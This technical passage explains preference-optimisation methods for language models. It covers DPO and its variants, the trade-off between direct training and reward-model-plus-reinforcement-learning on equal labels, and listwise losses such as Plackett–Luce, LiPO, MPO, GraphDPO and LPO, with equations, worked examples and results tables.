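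Other remedies change how hard training pushes the rejected response down. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, argue that most of the damage occurs when the rejected response is already very improbable, because pushing it further down gains little and takes probability from other responses as well. They multiply the rejected response's log ratio by a gate $g$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-g\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big),$$

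where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. At $s=0.2$ the gate is 0.99 and the loss is almost ordinary DPO. At $s=0.05$ it is 0.08, and the downward push nearly disappears.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, using 5,000 pairs of dialogue responses. The figures are changes in log probability relative to the model before preference training:

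| Method | Gap between chosen and rejected | Chosen response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift (weakens the rejected term for all pairs) | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO (ties implicit scores to fixed targets) | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift had the widest gap and DPO the next widest, but both did by far the most damage to everything else, so a developer who monitored only the gap would have picked the wrong methods. IPO's fixed target removed most of the fall in this comparison, though not in the one-word tests, where the two answers were much more alike. Gating also helped on three other models of up to 7 billion parameters, and AI judges tended to favour the gated models' responses. The table's ranking of remedies comes from tests on one very small model,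 and a higher probability for the chosen response does not guarantee better answers. DPO has made many models better at following instructions despite displacement, so Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often harmless for that task.

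## Direct training, reward models and reinforcement learning on equal data

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference labels and cannot buy more. The developer can train the policy on them directly, with DPO or one of its variants, or fit a reward model to them and use it to score new responses from the policy. Those scores can be used for reinforcement learning with PPO or to build new pairs for DPO. The reward-model route needs no more labels than direct training, but it involves generating and scoring many more responses.

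### Why the two routes should tie

In theory, DPO and reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning should perform equally well. Reward-model training and DPO both fit scores to maximise the probability of the labels under Bradley–Terry. If both choose from the same score functions, they find the same best fit, and reinforcement learning only converts it into the policy that DPO has already found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any number of labels and any choice of labelled responses, provided that training reaches the exact optimum and the network can represent it.

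Even if a reward model labels a million new pairs, its labels add no information about what people prefer, because the model derives them from the original 10,000 labels. If a reward model does help, one of the proof's conditions must not hold. The main proposed explanation is that a network needs fewer labels to learn to judge responses than to learn to write them.

### Why judging may need fewer labels

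Swamy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a maze. A few example routes can show that reaching the goal is good and walking through a wall is bad, which is enough to judge a route. A policy that generates routes has to learn which way to turn at every point.

A language model faces a similar problem because it writes one token at a time. Its optimal probability for the next token depends on how the response is likely to continue. For a partial response, the relevant value is

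$$q=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{completions}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

and the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q/\beta}$, then rescales. Suppose an answer can open in two ways, and $\beta=1$. The reference policy completes the first opening with a response that scores 2 half the time and one that scores −1 the other half. It always completes the second with a response that scores 1. The values are 1.36 and 1, so the optimal policy shifts towards the first opening. If the reference policy completed the first opening well only 10% of the time, its value would fall to 0.07 and the optimal policy would shift towards the second. The scores of the finished responses are identical in both cases, so a reward model has the same thing to learn. The policy has to learn the scores combined with the reference model's probabilities.

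Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, turn this difference into a bound on the number of labels. They construct a task with two-token responses in which $d$ features describe each token, but only $k$ of the first token's features affect the score. The error after training on $L$ labels is the average squared mistake in the score difference between the two responses of a pair:

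$$\text{reward model: } \tilde O\!\left(\frac{k\log d}{L}\right),\qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{L}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ denotes an upper limit and $\Omega$ denotes a lower limit, both up to constants, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. With 1,000 features ($d$) of which 50 matter ($k$), $k\log d$ is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many labels as DPO if the constants were equal. Having 5% of features matter is realistic, since Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features.

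The theorem establishes an advantage only for a reward model trained by an impractical method. The model achieves this error only if its training method limits it to $k$ features, and finding the best set of 50 among 1,000 is impractical. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, but its guaranteed error is larger, at $\sqrt{k\log d/L}$. The lower limit for DPO applies once $L$ reaches roughly $d^2$, or a million labels in this example. At that point the faster method's guaranteed error is about 0.019, while DPO's error is of order 0.001. The theorem also does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

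Their experiment is closer to practice. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about safe and helpful answers. They trained one copy as an ordinary reward model and another with DPO, then used the DPO model's implicit scores as a second reward model. When labels were scarce, the ordinary reward model was more accurate at judging both which answer was better and which was safer. This supports the claim that judging needs fewer labels, although the experiment measured only the accuracy of the scores, not the quality of a policy trained on them.

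Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the final policies instead. They assume that scores are linear in $d_R$ features and that the logarithm of the policy is linear, up to normalisation, in $d_P$ features. Leaving aside a term for the KL penalty, the average true score falls short of the best possible by

$$\text{reward model and reinforcement learning: } \tilde\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{L}}\right),\qquad \text{DPO: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta L}\right),$$

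where $\Theta$ means that the upper and lower limits have the same form. Take 100 features for each and $\beta=0.1$, and set the unknown constants to 1. With 1,000 labels the shortfall is 0.32 for the reward-model route and 1.0 for DPO. With 10,000 labels both are 0.1, and with 100,000 DPO is ahead, at 0.01 against 0.03.

This crossover depends on keeping $\beta$ fixed. A larger $\beta$ reduces DPO's sampling error but holds the policy closer to the reference, and Nika and colleagues find that the best compromise is $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/L}$. DPO's shortfall then becomes $\sqrt{d_P/L}$, the same form as for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, so the two differ only in the number of features. If the policy needs four times as many features as the reward model, DPO needs about four times as many labels for the same shortfall. Nobody knows the equivalent of $d_R$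 and $d_P$ for a real language model. Parameter counts are a poor substitute, because networks with billions of parameters learn useful preferences from a few thousand labels.

### When a second model does harm

If a reward model cannot represent the true scores, its errors lead to errors in the policy trained on it. Suppose A, B and C are the only answers to the question about the sky, with scores of 2, 1 and −1, and the reward model always gives A and C the same score. With unlimited labels, it scores both slightly below B, because A beats B 73% of the time but C beats B only 12% of the time. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=1$, reinforcement learning then gives B a probability of 40% and A only 30%. DPO with an unrestricted policy gives A 71%, which is optimal.

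The earlier example in which the policy had to give A and C equal probability favoured reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues prove that these cases are typical when labels are unlimited and training is exact:

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both routes reach it | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
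| **Policy cannot** | Reinforcement learning is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy have the same limits, reinforcement learning and ordinary DPO perform equally well, but DPO on fresh samples from the policy can beat both. But Shi and colleagues give an example where only the policy is restricted and DPO still does worse than reinforcement learning, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate reinforcement learning.

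They tested the claims in the table with GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model as the source of true scores. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they instead let only the last block and output layer of the reward model learn. Online DPO also did better when they restricted both networks, probably because the reward model was too weak. The capacity of each network therefore matters, but these tests provide little evidence about label efficiency because reinforcement learning with the strong reward model used the true scores instead of learning them from labels.

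More labels cannot correct a reward model whose form is unable to represent the true score. In Nika and colleagues' analysis, if the best linear reward model is within $\varepsilon$ of the true score for every response, the upper bound on the shortfall of the reward-model route includes an extra $2\varepsilon$ that does not shrink as $L$ grows. DPO avoids this term if its policy family contains the optimum and $\beta$ shrinks as the number of labels grows. Reinforcement learning can make the shortfall worse by moving the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, as happened to the policy that answered everything with exclamation marks.

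Both routes share one source of error, which is the assumption that preferences come from scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how badly a set of preferences violates it. Let $f(y_1,y_2)$ be the log odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. If scores explain the preferences, these log odds cancel around any triangle:

$$f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)=0.$$

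A consistent ranking can also fail this test. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they prefer A to C 90% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates exactly.

Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over random triples of responses and call the result the triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, DPO's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor by no more than

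$$A+\frac{\mathcal I}{24}+8\,\mathfrak R_L+2c\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2L}}.$$

The term $A$ shrinks as the network grows. $\mathfrak R_L$ measures how easily the network can fit random noise in $L$ examples, and $c=\log(1+e^{2B})$ if training keeps every score between $-B$ and $B$. For the earlier cycle of 75% preferences, $\mathcal I/24$ is 0.10 if the three responses are equally common. The true excess is 0.087 for any scoring model, including a reward model, regardless of the network's size or the number of labels.

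The bound is too loose for a developer to use in deciding how many labels to buy. With $B=1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 10,000 labels, the last term is 0.058. Even if the other terms were zero, the bound would guarantee only that DPO's accuracy in predicting preferences is within 34 percentage points of the best possible.

### Experiments on the same labels

Swamy and colleagues ran the closest test of the theoretical tie between direct training and the reward-model route. They trained Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model and an offline DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human labels. For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both routes used DPO, so differences between DPO and PPO could not affect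 the comparison. The hyperparameters and number of gradient steps were the same.

The reward-model route had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers reduced the number of labels. Applying the reward-model procedure to a policy already trained with offline DPO improved it further, without new human labels.

This comparison holds the labels and updates equal, but not the generated responses. Only the reward-model method had 25 candidates to choose from, and its training pairs came from the current policy, while the human-labelled pairs came from a mixture of older models. Some of the gap may come from these fresher samples or from wider margins between the chosen and rejected responses. When the fine-tuned model generated all the responses and GPT-4o labelled them, a first round of reward-model training only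 matched offline DPO, though a round added after offline DPO still helped.

Two follow-up tests support the idea that the gap depends on how much easier judging is than generating. The first used two-word summaries, which left the policy little to plan, and the reward-model procedure added at most about 1 percentage point. The second measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order as in a human summary. Judging by this measure requires knowing the human summary, which would also make it easy to generate a good answer. The reward-model procedure brought no improvement in this test. Choosing from many candidates is therefore not enough to produce a gain, although the two-word summaries may also have left fewer differences to exploit.

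Comparing the models as scorers, without further policy training, gives cleaner evidence. Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers on the same labels: an ordinary reward model, a model whose score was the sum of its token log probabilities, and a DPO model. The reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability model and then the DPO model. They ranked the same way when each picked the best of many summaries. Making the reward model much smaller than the policy barely affected its picks, which fits the view that judging summaries is a relatively simple task. The reward model thus learned more from the same labels, but these results do not show how many labels DPO would need to match it.

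The combination of a reward model with a direct loss predates these experiments. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They wanted training pairs from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, but nobody can sample from it before training. RSO fits a reward model to the labels, samples candidates from the fine-tuned model, and keeps each one with probability

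$$e^{(r(x,y)-r_{\max})/\beta},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score in the set. In the sky example with $\beta=1$, this keeps A every time, D 61% of the time, B 37% and C 5%. The kept responses then appear in exactly the proportions of the optimal policy. The reward model labels pairs of kept responses, and the policy trains on those pairs. About half of the candidates are wasted in this example, and at $\beta=0.1$ about three-quarters are, since almost only A survives. Later online methods avoid much of this waste by sampling from the policy as it improves.

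Published comparisons with PPO are harder to interpret, because the reward model and the tuning often change along with the algorithm. In the original DPO paper, DPO beat PPO at steering film reviews towards positive sentiment. Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three passes over the data. The weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the true scores.

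Tuning probably accounts for part of the difference. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) made PPO consistently better than DPO by using large batches, rescaling the learning signal and updating the reference policy slowly during training, in tests that included Llama models on safety and programming tasks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that PPO could outperform DPO on Tülu 2 models if it had a good reward model. A strong reward model has often been trained on more varied preference data than the policy would have had under DPO. Unless both methods use the same labels, PPO's advantage may reflect extra data instead of better use of each label.

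### Direct comparison matters more than the named loss

Direct training also requires a choice of loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) at T-Tech, the research arm of the Russian group T-Technologies, compared eight losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning that their preference terms depend on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The researchers call APO-Zero, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) pointwise because these push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down separately, though Cal-DPO also includes a pairwise term.

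The main experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model first learned from demonstrations in the UltraChat dataset and then from the same preference pairs in UltraFeedback. For every loss, the researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests with an AI judge, were:

| Loss | Type | Win rate |
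|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% |
| ORPO (preference term only) | Pairwise | 20.9% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% |
| ASFT (preference term only) | Pointwise | 13.5% |

The model scored 2.6% before preference training. The 95% intervals extend about 1.5 to 2 percentage points either side, so the ranking within each group is uncertain, as is the small gap between DPO and APO-Zero. The difference between the groups is clearer, with pairwise losses averaging 20.1% and pointwise losses 15.3%. Mistral 7B also did better with every pairwise loss than with any pointwise one. To test whether chance could explain this, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four. For the 8B model, the p-value was 0.014 (1 in 70) on every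 measure, the lowest this test can produce.

The advantage did not appear everywhere, and results for the 3B model on UltraFeedback were mixed. When summarising Reddit posts, the same model won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with seven of the eight losses, and the pointwise APO-Zero gave the highest win rate. With only 500 test posts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so most of those differences could be noise. On maths problems with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, pairwise losses matched or beat pointwise ones.

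Tuning had larger effects than the choice among pairwise losses. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO in its original one-stage form reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 23.4% for DPO. It reached 24.1% when the researchers fine-tuned the model first and then used only ORPO's preference term. ORPO and ASFT also lack DPO's scaling parameter $\beta$. Adding and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on the Reddit task by 43.4 percentage points and ORPO's by 7.0. Researchers who left either method at its default settings could easily have blamed the loss for results caused by poor tuning.

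The study also varied the number of demonstrations used before preference training. All eight losses reached at least 95% of their full-data performance with about 10% of UltraChat, or some 20,800 examples. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than most alternatives. The number of preference labels stayed the same, so the saving was only in demonstrations.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that training with a pointwise loss is partly wasted on changes that do not affect the ranking. Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. With $\beta$ absorbed into the scores, DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weights of 0.27, while ASFT uses weights of 0.12 and 0.73. Much of ASFT's push lowers the average score for the prompt, even though a preference label carries no information about that average. A model with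 limited capacity may then have less of it left to correct pairs that it still ranks wrongly.

If this explanation is right, the difference should be greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks the model has more capacity than it needs, and on very hard ones neither kind of loss achieves much. Toy experiments and measurements on real data support the explanation, but the researchers only studied fixed sets of pairs and left out KTO, which is also pointwise.

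## Objectives that compare more than two responses

DPO compares two responses at a time. A developer who has sampled eight candidates for a prompt can train on the best and the worst and discard the other six, or train on all 28 pairs. Several newer losses compare the whole set at once, and their developers claim that this makes better use of the same candidates. That is true only if a ranked set contains more information than a pair and the loss uses that information.

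### What a ranking contains

There are 24 ways to order four responses, so a ranking of four contains at most $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. The limit for $N$ responses is $\log_2(N!)$, which is 1 bit for two and 15.3 bits for eight. A label that names only the best response contains at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is 1, 2 and 3 bits for two, four and eight responses.

A ranking contains the maximum number of bits only if every order is equally likely beforehand. If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, some orders are much more likely than others, and the ranking contains about 3.2 bits on average under the model described below. These bits can also be noise. A random ranking of eight responses contains 15.3 bits, none of which concern quality. Calculating how much information a ranking gives about the scores requires a model of how people rank responses.

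### The Plackett–Luce model and its DPO form

The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks. The labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the response's score:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_N\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

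For two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In longer rankings, the probability that one response ranks above another still follows Bradley–Terry, regardless of the other responses in the set.

The DPO version follows from the same substitution as before. The unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels again, because adding it to every score multiplies all the exponentials in a fraction by the same factor. Writing $s_k=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x)\big)$ for the policy's implicit score, the loss for one ranking is

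$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N}e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose four responses have implicit scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeller ranks them in that order. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. The first response is picked first with probability 7.39/11.48, or 0.644. The second is picked next from the remaining three with probability 0.665, and the third is picked over the fourth with probability 0.731. The product of these probabilities is 0.313, and the loss is its negative logarithm, 1.16.

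The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available. This is doubtful when several candidates are nearly identical, as samples from one language model often are. If two answers are equally good, each wins half the time. Adding a paraphrase of the first answer cuts the second's chance to a third under Plackett–Luce, but a labeller who is undecided between the two kinds of answer might still choose the second kind half the time.

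### One ranking or all of its pairs

A developer can also split the ranking into six pairs and add up the six ordinary DPO losses. In the example the sum is 1.24, which corresponds to a probability of 0.289 that six separate judgements all agree with the ranking. This differs from the ranking's probability under Plackett–Luce because separate judgements can contradict one another. When all four scores are equal, Plackett–Luce gives each order a probability of 1/24, while the six pairs give 1/64.

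Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed both ways of fitting a reward model in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. If the true score is linear in known features and people rank according to Plackett–Luce, both estimates converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows. The estimate from the full ranking formula is asymptotically more efficient, meaning its error is smaller for the same large number of rankings.

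For candidates of nearly equal quality, the size of the difference can be calculated. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a change in the scores. Added up over the responses, picking the best of $m$ equal responses gives $1-1/m$ units, so a single comparison gives 1/2. A ranking consists of picks from $N$, $N-1$ and so on down to 2 responses, and is therefore worth

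$$2\sum_{m=2}^{N}\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)$$

independent comparisons. Allowing for the correlation between pairs from one ranking, the pairwise estimate gets the equivalent of $3N(N-1)/(2N+2)$:

| Candidates | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of naming only the best | Worth of the ranking, split into pairs | Worth of the ranking, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
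| 8 | 28 | 1.8 | 9.3 | 10.6 |

The objection that comparisons within a prompt repeat each other is therefore partly right. The 28 pairs from a ranking of eight carry only as much information as nine to eleven separate judgements, because a labeller who overrates one response gets several pairs wrong at once. They still provide about six times as much information as naming the best response. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses 6% of the information with four candidates, 12% with eight, and close to a quarter with very long rankings. Collecting the ranking therefore matters much more than which of the two losses the developer chooses.

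These figures concern the scores of responses to a single prompt, and leave out the variety that more prompts would add.

The InstructGPT team split its rankings of four to nine responses into pairs and put all pairs from a prompt into one update to avoid overfitting. With nine candidates, this also meant that the reward model processed nine responses instead of 72, two for each of the 36 pairs. The team averaged the loss over a prompt's pairs, which gives every ranking the same total weight and prevents long rankings from dominating. But by the calculation above, a ranking of nine is worth about three times as much as a ranking of four, so equal weights give it too little influence.

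### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Plackett–Luce treats a mistake at the bottom of a ranking much like one at the top. Research on search engines has long done otherwise, because users mostly look at the first few results. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies a loss from that field to language models. Each response has a quality grade $\psi$, for example from a reward model, and a position $\tau$ in the policy's own current ranking by implicit score. The loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses:

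$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LiPO}}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\;\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|\;\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big).$$

The first factor is large when the grades differ a lot, and the second when swapping the two responses would change the top of the list. If the grades are 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the policy already ranks the responses correctly, then relative to the comparison between the worst two responses, the comparison between the best two has about 21 times the weight, and the one between the best and the worst has about 57 times. With only two candidates, the weight depends only on their grades, and the loss is the DPO loss multiplied by that weight.

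LiPO needs a grade for every response, so a ranking alone is not enough unless the developer assigns a grade to each position. The weights also depend on the scale of the grades, which is arbitrary.

### Contrasting a chosen set with a rejected set

Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) needs less detail. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide the candidates into a chosen set $Y^+$ and a rejected set $Y^-$ and maximise the chance that a single Plackett–Luce pick comes from the chosen set:

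$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in Y^+}e^{s(y)}}{\sum_{y\in Y^+}e^{s(y)}+\sum_{y\in Y^-}e^{s(y)}}.$$

With one response in each set, this objective is the same as DPO. People can supply the sets, or a developer can form them from reward-model scores. In experiments with fresh samples, Gupta and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and used the top two as the chosen set and the bottom two as the rejected set.

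Because the loss depends on the sum over the chosen set, a single high-scoring response can be enough to make it small. Suppose two chosen responses have implicit scores of 2 and 0, and two rejected ones have scores of 0. Training then pushes the first chosen response up about seven times as hard as the second. Over many steps, this can concentrate probability on whichever chosen response already scores highest.

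A weighted version adds a bonus to a response's implicit score based on how far its reward is from the average reward for that prompt. The paper contains two formulas for this bonus. One uses the absolute distance, which makes training push down harder on exceptionally bad responses, while the other uses the signed distance, which makes training push down on them less.

Gupta and colleagues also claim that MPO reduces "alignment bias" in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses per prompt. The proof concerns a measurable attribute of responses, such as length, and assumes that:

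- the $k$ chosen responses for a prompt are independent draws from the distribution of all acceptable responses,
- the attribute's standard deviation within that distribution is at most $\sigma_{\max}$ for every prompt, and
- the model can represent the true distribution.

It then sets the trained model's average for the attribute to the average over the chosen responses. An average of $k$ independent draws has an expected error of at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt{k}$, which gives the result. If the standard deviation of length is 100 tokens, the expected error is at most 100 tokens with one chosen response and 50 with four.

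The proof does not use the MPO loss, so it supports few conclusions about MPO. The result would hold for any method that reproduced the average of its chosen responses, but the example above shows that MPO can instead favour one of them. The proof also assumes that the chosen responses are independent draws from all acceptable responses, which the top two of five are not. The error in an overall average shrinks as the total number of chosen responses grows, so the proof is no reason to sample more responses per prompt instead of using more prompts.

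### Ties and responses that cannot be ranked

A program that checks maths answers marks each one right or wrong, so most candidates tie. A loss that requires a strict ranking then has to put the tied responses in an arbitrary order and learn from it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with GraphDPO, developed at Amazon. The method sorts the candidates into levels and compares each response only with those on lower levels. If $D(i)$ is the set of responses below response $i$, its loss is

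$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+\sum_{j\in D(i)}e^{s_j}},$$

and GraphDPO averages this over all responses that have something below them. With two untied candidates it is DPO. With a strict ranking it is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by $N-1$.

In one programming example, two of eight programs passed all the tests, three passed 60% of them and three passed none. Of the 28 pairs, 21 are between programs at different levels and contribute to the loss, while the seven ties contribute nothing. With only two levels, GraphDPO uses the same division as MPO but gives each good response its own term. In the earlier example with chosen scores of 2 and 0, GraphDPO pushes the weaker response up about three times as hard as the stronger one, whereas MPO pushes the stronger one harder.

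GraphDPO can in principle use any partial order, which is a set of preferences that leaves some pairs undecided. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues ranked programs by the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes two easy tests beats one that passes a single hard test.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use a stricter rule. One response beats another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. Suppose $y_1$ passes tests 1 and 2, $y_2$ passes only test 3, and $y_3$ passes only test 1. Then $y_1$ beats $y_3$, and nothing is known about $y_2$. Three complete rankings fit this result, one for each position that $y_2$ could take. Their method, partial-order likelihood policy optimisation (POLPO), adds the Plackett–Luce probabilities of all rankings that fit. Here the sum is

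$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}},$$

and the score of $y_2$ drops out.

POLPO and GraphDPO differ when several responses beat the same one. Suppose $y_1$ and $y_2$ both beat $y_3$, and all scores are equal. POLPO uses the Plackett–Luce probability that $y_3$ comes last, which is 1/3. GraphDPO multiplies two separate probabilities of 1/2 and gets 1/4, which is also what splitting the result into pairs gives. POLPO computes its sum over subsets of the candidates, and eight candidates have 256 subsets. In the coding experiments this added less than 0.1% to training time, but the number of subsets doubles with each extra candidate.

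### Matching a target distribution

A reward says how much better one response is than another, and a ranking discards that information. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, use the rewards to set a target probability for every candidate. If $R_k$ is the reward of response $k$, $\tau$ is now a temperature, and the responses come from the current policy, the target is

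$$w_k=\frac{e^{R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}.$$

The policy's own distribution over the candidates is $P_k=e^{u_k}/\sum_j e^{u_j}$, where $u_k$ is the log ratio between the policy being trained and the frozen copy that generated the responses. Qu and colleagues average the log probabilities over tokens, as SimPO does. One version of listwise policy optimisation (LPO) minimises the KL divergence from the target:

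$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LPO}}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_k\log\frac{w_k}{P_k}.$$

For two candidates, the target for the first is $w=\sigma\big((R_1-R_2)/\tau\big)$. With $\Delta=u_1-u_2$, the loss becomes

$$-w\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-\Delta)+\text{constant}.$$

This is a DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and a soft label, as if a fraction $w$ of labellers had preferred the first response. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the temperature is 0.5, $w$ is 0.88 and the loss is lowest at $\Delta=2$. So LPO has a finite target for $\Delta$, as IPO does, while ordinary DPO keeps increasing it. As the temperature approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 and only the ordinary DPO term remains.

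The losses also differ in which responses they push. The following table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the implicit scores of four ranked responses at the start of training, when all implicit scores are zero. MPO and GraphDPO treat the top two as good and the bottom two as bad, and LPO uses rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 with a temperature of 1. The learning rate scales all the values in a row, so only their relative values matter.

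| Loss | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst | +0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| DPO on all six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| MPO | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| GraphDPO | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| LPO | +0.39 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.22 |

Plackett–Luce pushes down hardest on the worst response, because that response is a candidate in every pick and is never chosen. LPO acts mostly on the best response and slightly lowers the second-best, because the second-best response's reward is too small to give it more than a quarter of the target.

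### Measured gains over pairwise DPO

Liu and colleagues compared several of these losses on the same budget of eight fresh responses per prompt. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and on the APPS programming problems. DPO used only the best and worst of the eight. The figures are percentages of maths problems solved and of programming tests passed:

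| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on best and worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Plackett–Luce on a strict ranking | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| MPO | 90.0 | 84.5 | 67.7 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

LiPO gained 2.6 points over DPO on GSM8K, 2.7 on MATH-500 and 0.6 on APPS. MPO gained on both maths tests but not on programming. GraphDPO gained between 4.6 and 5.4 points. The standard deviations across training runs were mostly below one point, so GraphDPO's lead is larger than chance would explain.

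Some of GraphDPO's lead probably doesn't come from comparing more responses. When Liu and colleagues ran it with two candidates, where its loss is ordinary DPO, it scored 88.8% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for DPO on the best and worst of eight. The strict-ranking loss with two candidates is also DPO except when the responses tie, and it scored only 86.7%, so skipping ties seems to help in itself. Going from two candidates to eight raised GraphDPO's score by another 3.6 points.

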